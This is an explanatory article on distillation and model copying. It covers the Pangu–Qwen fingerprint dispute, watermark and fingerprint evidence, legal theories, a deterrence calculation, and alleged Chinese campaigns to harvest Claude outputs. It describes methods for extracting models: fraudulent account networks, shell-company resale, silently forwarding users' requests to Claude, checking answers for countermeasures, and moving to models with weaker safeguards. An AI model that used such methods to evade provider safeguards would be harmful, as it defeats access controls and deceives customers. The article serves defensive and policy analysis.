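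*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that the accusers also found a copyright notice in Huawei's code naming Alibaba's Qwen team.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the licences and labelled the code properly. That would explain the copyright notice, which concerns the code and not the weights. Some commentators objected that the spread of the weights is too crude a measure to prove copying. Alibaba had not commented when zhangxinyue's article appeared.

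The correlation is suspicious, but the original paper did not show how often unrelated models would correlate as strongly. It compared twelve models, or only 66 pairs, and models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9. Later tests support the method in general but do not make it decisive. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it detected between 83% and 92% of derivatives at a false-positive rate of 3%. That comparison tested copies with ordinary changes and did not include a model rebuilt with a new design and trained on the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported. Huawei's training logs and early checkpoints would be far better evidence than either side's argument about the curves.

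Bin Adil and Aamir recall that the accusers' repository disappeared and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. People argued for days over a score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, therefore prints such background scores beside every result. At most, it reports that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's, and it names no parent when the evidence is weak. It wrongly reported derivation in none of 107 difficult comparisons, though the true rate of such errors could still be nearly 3%.

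Even proof that Pangu came from Qwen would not have shown that Huawei stole anything. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify the model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. The dispute was about credit and whether Huawei's account of how it built the model was true.

### What the law requires

Breach of contract is the most natural basis for a claim about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of a "violation of our terms of service and regional access restrictions" (Fortune, 2026). The accusation rested on account and usage records. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Logs can show that someone collected answers against the rules, and an inherited watermark could be evidence that a particular model was trained on those answers.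 Neither identifies the person behind a false name, and a developer who only downloaded a dataset may never have agreed to the terms.

In *Fastcase v. Alexi*, an American dispute over legal data, Fastcase claims that Alexi used a licensed database to train a competing AI research product, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). Alexi reportedly denies that this was a breach. Alexi received the data under a signed licence, so Fastcase does not need a statistical test to show where it came from.

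Copyright fits distillation less well. The claimant must own the copyright in a work and show that the defendant copied protected expression from it. In the United States, only works with a human author qualify, and AI providers' terms often give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. It is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are numbers produced by a training process. In the closest recent case, the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in a dispute over content from the Westlaw database. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI litigation almost immediately.

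Trade secret law is a better fit for stolen weights. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the defendant must either have obtained it improperly or have used it when they knew or had reason to know that someone else had obtained it improperly. A fingerprint match with a model its owner never released would be strong evidence of use. Answers sold to any customer are hardly secret, although hidden reasoning might qualify. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the growing number of such suits partly to the lack of other protection for AI technology.

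A fingerprint can show whose weights are in a model, but not what the model's developer knew about them. The defendant's knowledge can be the hardest part to prove. A federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI and did not allow xAI to amend it again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not made a plausible case that OpenAI knew it was receiving or using secrets from people who had left xAI.

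A test based on a model's answers may be most useful at the start of a case. In the United States, a claimant whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can demand relevant documents from the other side, which might include training data and the model's weights. Training records could directly settle whether the model was copied. If they didn't, the claimant could run the much stronger watermark tests that use the weights.

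By early December 2026, no widely reported court ruling had weighed an inherited watermark or a model fingerprint as evidence of copying, though less prominent rulings may exist. American federal judges deciding whether to admit a scientific method consider, among other things, whether researchers have tested it, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. The published error rates for the best test of inherited watermarks come from student models with at most about 8 billion parameters, nearly all trained on maths. A defendant with a much larger model would have good grounds to challenge those rates.

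## Whether proof after the event stops copying

Even if courts come to accept inherited watermarks and fingerprints as evidence, a provider can prove that a competitor copied its model only after the competitor has the copy. The proof can still reduce theft if the consequences for that competitor deter other potential copiers.

### The argument for deterrence

With good evidence, a provider could sue for damages, ask its government for sanctions, press cloud companies and model-hosting sites to ban the copy, and warn the copier's customers. An anonymous hobbyist has little to fear from these measures, but a large company with foreign customers and subsidiaries has much more to lose, and its lawyers might stop its engineers from training on answers of doubtful origin.

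An imperfect test can deter copiers if they think it might catch them. Anyone who publishes a student's weights could also be caught by a test invented later. Chang and colleagues' 2026 method detects many students that the 2024 test for inherited watermarks missed, so a copier who relied on the older test's weakness would have underestimated the risk.

Watermarks are also easy to add, so even a small deterrent effect could justify them. That effect would be hard to measure, because logs don't record a laboratory's decision not to copy a model.

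### Weighing the gain against the penalty

Economists often analyse crime by comparing what an offender gains with the penalty the offender can expect. A copier who cares only about money will go ahead if

G > d × e × L,

where G is the gain from copying, d is the probability that the owner detects and proves it, e is the probability that a penalty then follows, and L is the cost of that penalty to the copier.

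Suppose copying saves a laboratory $100 million and the penalty is $500 million. The table shows the expected penalty for two detection rates and two enforcement rates.

| Probability of detection | Expected penalty with 2% enforcement | Expected penalty with 50% enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 million | $75 million |
| 99% | $9.9 million | $247.5 million |

The copier loses money only in the last combination. With a 2% chance of enforcement, it still comes out about $90 million ahead when detection is near-certain, so a better test doesn't change its decision. Even if detection were certain, the copier would go ahead unless the chance of enforcement rose above 20% or the penalty rose above $5 billion. With a 50% chance of enforcement, better detection is enough to deter it. A more sensitive watermark test is therefore most useful to a provider that can already punish the copiers it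 catches.

Some costs follow from exposure alone, without a court or a government. If customers leave as soon as they hear the proof, and the copier loses C as a result, the expected penalty becomes d × (C + e × L). With C at $120 million and enforcement still at 2%, the expected penalty is about $39 million at 30% detection and $129 million at 99%. Better detection would then be enough to deter the copier, so loss of customers is the most promising way for watermarks and fingerprints to discourage copying.

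Customers have shown little sign so far of reacting this strongly. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models had more weekly usage there than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to September 6, 2026, while US officials and companies repeatedly accused the Chinese developers of distillation. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and customers might give more weight to a test that outsiders can repeat than to an accusation based on private logs. But many customers mainly want a good model at a low price, and proof of copying would not make the model worse.

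Delay also weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A case can easily take years, and by the time of a judgment the developer might have replaced the disputed model several times. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Access controls reduce G, the copier's gain. If they cut it from $100 million to $9 million, even the expected penalty of $9.9 million would be enough to deter the copier. But the gain may not fall in proportion to the number of answers collected. Anthropic's September threat report, *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes internal research in which distillation gave significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the known campaigns had collected.

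### Where the argument breaks down

Watermark and fingerprint tests work only on a finished model, so they pose no risk to a distiller while it collects answers and trains. The distiller can postpone the risk further by keeping its first student model private and using it to write training data for a later model.

A court can order a company to pay damages or stop selling a model, but it would struggle to remove the copied ability from every later model the company built using the first. Damages are also a poor remedy for safety risks. Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help a laboratory reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges collected from it contain little about those subjects.

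Many copiers are also abroad or hard to identify. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, one of the Chinese laboratories it accuses, built a resale service for American models through a shell company that does not disclose its parent. SenseTime, another accused company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A watermark in those transcripts could pass to SenseTime's model, but a buyer of transcripts may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. A provider that wins in an American court gains little if the copier has no assets the court can reach.

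Finally, a watermark cannot expose copying from before the provider introduced it. Every harvesting period that Anthropic dated in its September report ended by July 2026, before Claude's text carried a mark. The answers collected in those periods will remain useful for training even after Claude's newer answers carry one.

The same report describes one kind of abuse that a watermark could expose while it is going on. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and used Claude's reasoning from them for training. If Claude's text had been watermarked at the time, a customer with access to a detector could have found the watermark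 in a single long answer supposedly from Moonshot's Kimi.

### A leak that Mistral identified but could not undo

The leak of Mistral's model Miqu in January 2024 shows that an owner may be able to do little even when there is no doubt about what happened. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked the model. VentureBeat quoted Mensch describing the leaked version as watermarked, but did not quote him on whether the watermark had helped trace the leak.

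Mensch commented on the model's Hugging Face page that the person who posted it might consider giving credit. He did not demand that Hugging Face take the model down. A demand would have achieved little by then, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them, and some soon published fine-tuned and merged versions.

Mistral's leaked model was old, so Mistral had less reason to fight than a company whose best model had leaked. A more valuable model would also have attracted more downloads before anyone could remove it. Identifying the source could still have helped Mistral decide which customers to trust with later models. Deterrence is probably most effective in cases like this, because the owner gives the weights to a few known customers who have signed contracts. If each customer's copy contains a different mark, an employee considering a leak has good reason to expect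 the owner to trace it.

### What happened after the first accusations

Distillation gives a larger set of cases. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting over 16 million exchanges. In September, it accused seven, including the same three. The reports give these counts:

| Laboratory | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No accusation | Over 151 million, May to July |
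| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | No accusation | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | No accusation | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accusation without a count |
| SenseTime | No accusation | Accusation without a count |

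The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. The combined count for Moonshot and DeepSeek, the two laboratories with counts in both reports, rose from about 3.6 million to 35 million.

Some of this increase may come from better detection. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers in the meantime and began tracing whole networks of accounts to particular organisations. If the true amount of distillation had not changed, the increase would mean that Anthropic missed more than 90% of it in February. That is possible, especially since the two reports cover different periods.

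The two explanations are hard to separate in Alibaba's case. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October publication from an American think tank, cites a June disclosure in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in its later count came after June 5, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found in the summer that more of the spring traffic belonged to Alibaba.

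Not every exchange adds new training data. Zhipu ran over 3 million exchanges in ten days, but mostly to clean up answers it had already collected. SCSP says all these figures are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

The repeated company names are better evidence than the totals. Anthropic attributes new campaigns to DeepSeek and Moonshot months after its public accusation in February, so the accusation did not stop them. They may have copied less than they would have without it, but the counts don't show this.

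This is a fair test of exposure without punishment, the situation in the left-hand column of the earlier table, and the outcome matched the calculation. It does not show what the laboratories would have done if the February accusation had lost them a large part of their business.

### What the accusations rested on

Anthropic identified the laboratories from its own records. In February, it reported tracing accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checking the timing of MiniMax's traffic against its public product plans. Anthropic also mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting", which here means recognising patterns in traffic, not fingerprints in a model.

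The September report similarly describes accounts, proxy networks and the content of requests. Several laboratories had used Claude for engineering work on their own distillation. SenseTime, for example, used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic presumably learned a good deal from such requests about what happened to the harvested answers.

Anthropic states that Alibaba used the answers to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it established this. An inherited watermark would have been most useful for this claim, because an independent examiner could have tested the Qwen models for it. Neither report cites a watermark or fingerprint test as evidence.

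### The government's advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government is probably aware of it.

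For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and abilities they say each company copied, but not the evidence. Some details are questionable. The agencies date one list of DeepSeek's alleged copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to the R1 and V3 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-OSS-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. These problems do not make the main accusation false, and the agencies may have good evidence that they cannot publish, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

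The agencies recommend three immediate steps to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for instance by looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.
2. Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share information between model providers, cloud companies and resellers, because distillers spread their requests across all of them.

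All three steps apply while the copier is still collecting answers, and none involves testing a finished student or punishing its developer. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a summary from a security group for water utilities, describes the recommendations as aimed primarily at model providers. The second step may be difficult against these copiers, since the agencies report that the copiers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures.

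### The replies from China

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Alibaba also did not immediately respond to questions about the 151 million exchanges (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, Chan reports. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese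 companies, according to Chen and Li.

If an independent examiner used a reliable test and found Claude's watermark in a new Qwen model, it would be much harder to call the accusation groundless. But the result would not refute the claim that such copying is normal and lawful. American laboratories are in an awkward position to dispute that claim because they face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies over their own training data, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

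China's threat of countermeasures also weakens deterrence, because the risk of retaliation makes the United States less likely to impose sanctions even when the proof is good.

### The penalties that followed

By early December 2026, the main consequence for the accused laboratories had been losing accounts. Anthropic reports that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. There had been no widely reported lawsuit by an American AI developer against any of the accused laboratories, and no widely reported US government fine or sanction specifically for distillation.

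American officials had discussed stronger action for months. In April, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the Trump administration was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable for industrial-scale distillation. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

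The most obvious sanction is the Entity List, a US government list of organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled technology without a licence. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The decision shows that diplomacy can easily make enforcement less likely, however good the evidence is.

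The government did put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex on the list in November, but the reason was a risk that Apex and six related companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba denies Apex ever diverted restricted chips and intends to fight the listing. The listing shows that the United States can impose a real penalty on a Chinese technology company when it chooses to.

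Supporters of tougher rules were still waiting for Congress to pass a law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and to pursue Entity List sanctions against laboratories implicated in distillation. A separate bipartisan bill would have the government develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance could help providers defend themselves, but it would not by itself penalize a foreign laboratory for copying.

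Enforcement is more realistic when the suspect is a person the police can arrest and the law clearly covers the conduct. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Fingerprint evidence is therefore a greater threat to someone who steals a model's weights from an American employer than watermark evidence is to a foreign laboratory.

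### What did slow copiers down

Copiers have changed targets when barriers made distillation harder. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

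Zhipu's behaviour supports one assumption of the deterrence argument, that copiers weigh the disadvantages of copying and change their plans. However, Zhipu changed its plans because useful answers were hard to get, and it moved to another target.

The company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, then fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, The Business Times reports. New US limits on access to chips in overseas data centres could delay the model further, into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure on Chinese developers from the chip rules and American AI companies' restrictions.

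This account is the most direct public evidence that any measure against distillation has slowed a competitor, but it rests on a single anonymous source, and the safeguards did not stop Zhipu from releasing a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November. The delay came from limits on what the company could collect. Nobody has reported a similar delay caused by a laboratory's fear of a later test.

### What would show deterrence working

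The best evidence would come from a penalty that threatened some copiers much more than others. If the United States began to sanction companies for proven distillation, laboratories with large foreign businesses would have more to lose than those that sell only within China. The first group might then cut its harvesting from 10 million exchanges a month to 4 million, and the second group only from 10 million to 9 million. Fear of sanctions would be a good explanation for that difference, because better access controls should have affected both groups.

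Providers would have to measure harvesting the same way before and after the penalty. Anthropic, for example, could run one fixed version of its classifiers on its logs from both periods, so that improved detection would not look like more copying. A fall in detected harvesting could still mean that copiers had hidden their accounts better or were buying transcripts from resellers. Providers could also test newly released models for inherited watermarks, but these tests would miss copiers who had learned to remove the marks.

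Claude's watermark is a poor natural experiment for testing whether watermarks deter copying. Anthropic introduced it in August 2026 and reported much stronger access controls in October, so either could explain any drop in harvesting that autumn. Distillers' choice of teacher model might be better evidence. If they consistently preferred a model without a watermark to a watermarked one that was equally capable, cheap and easy to access, it would probably be because they feared detection.
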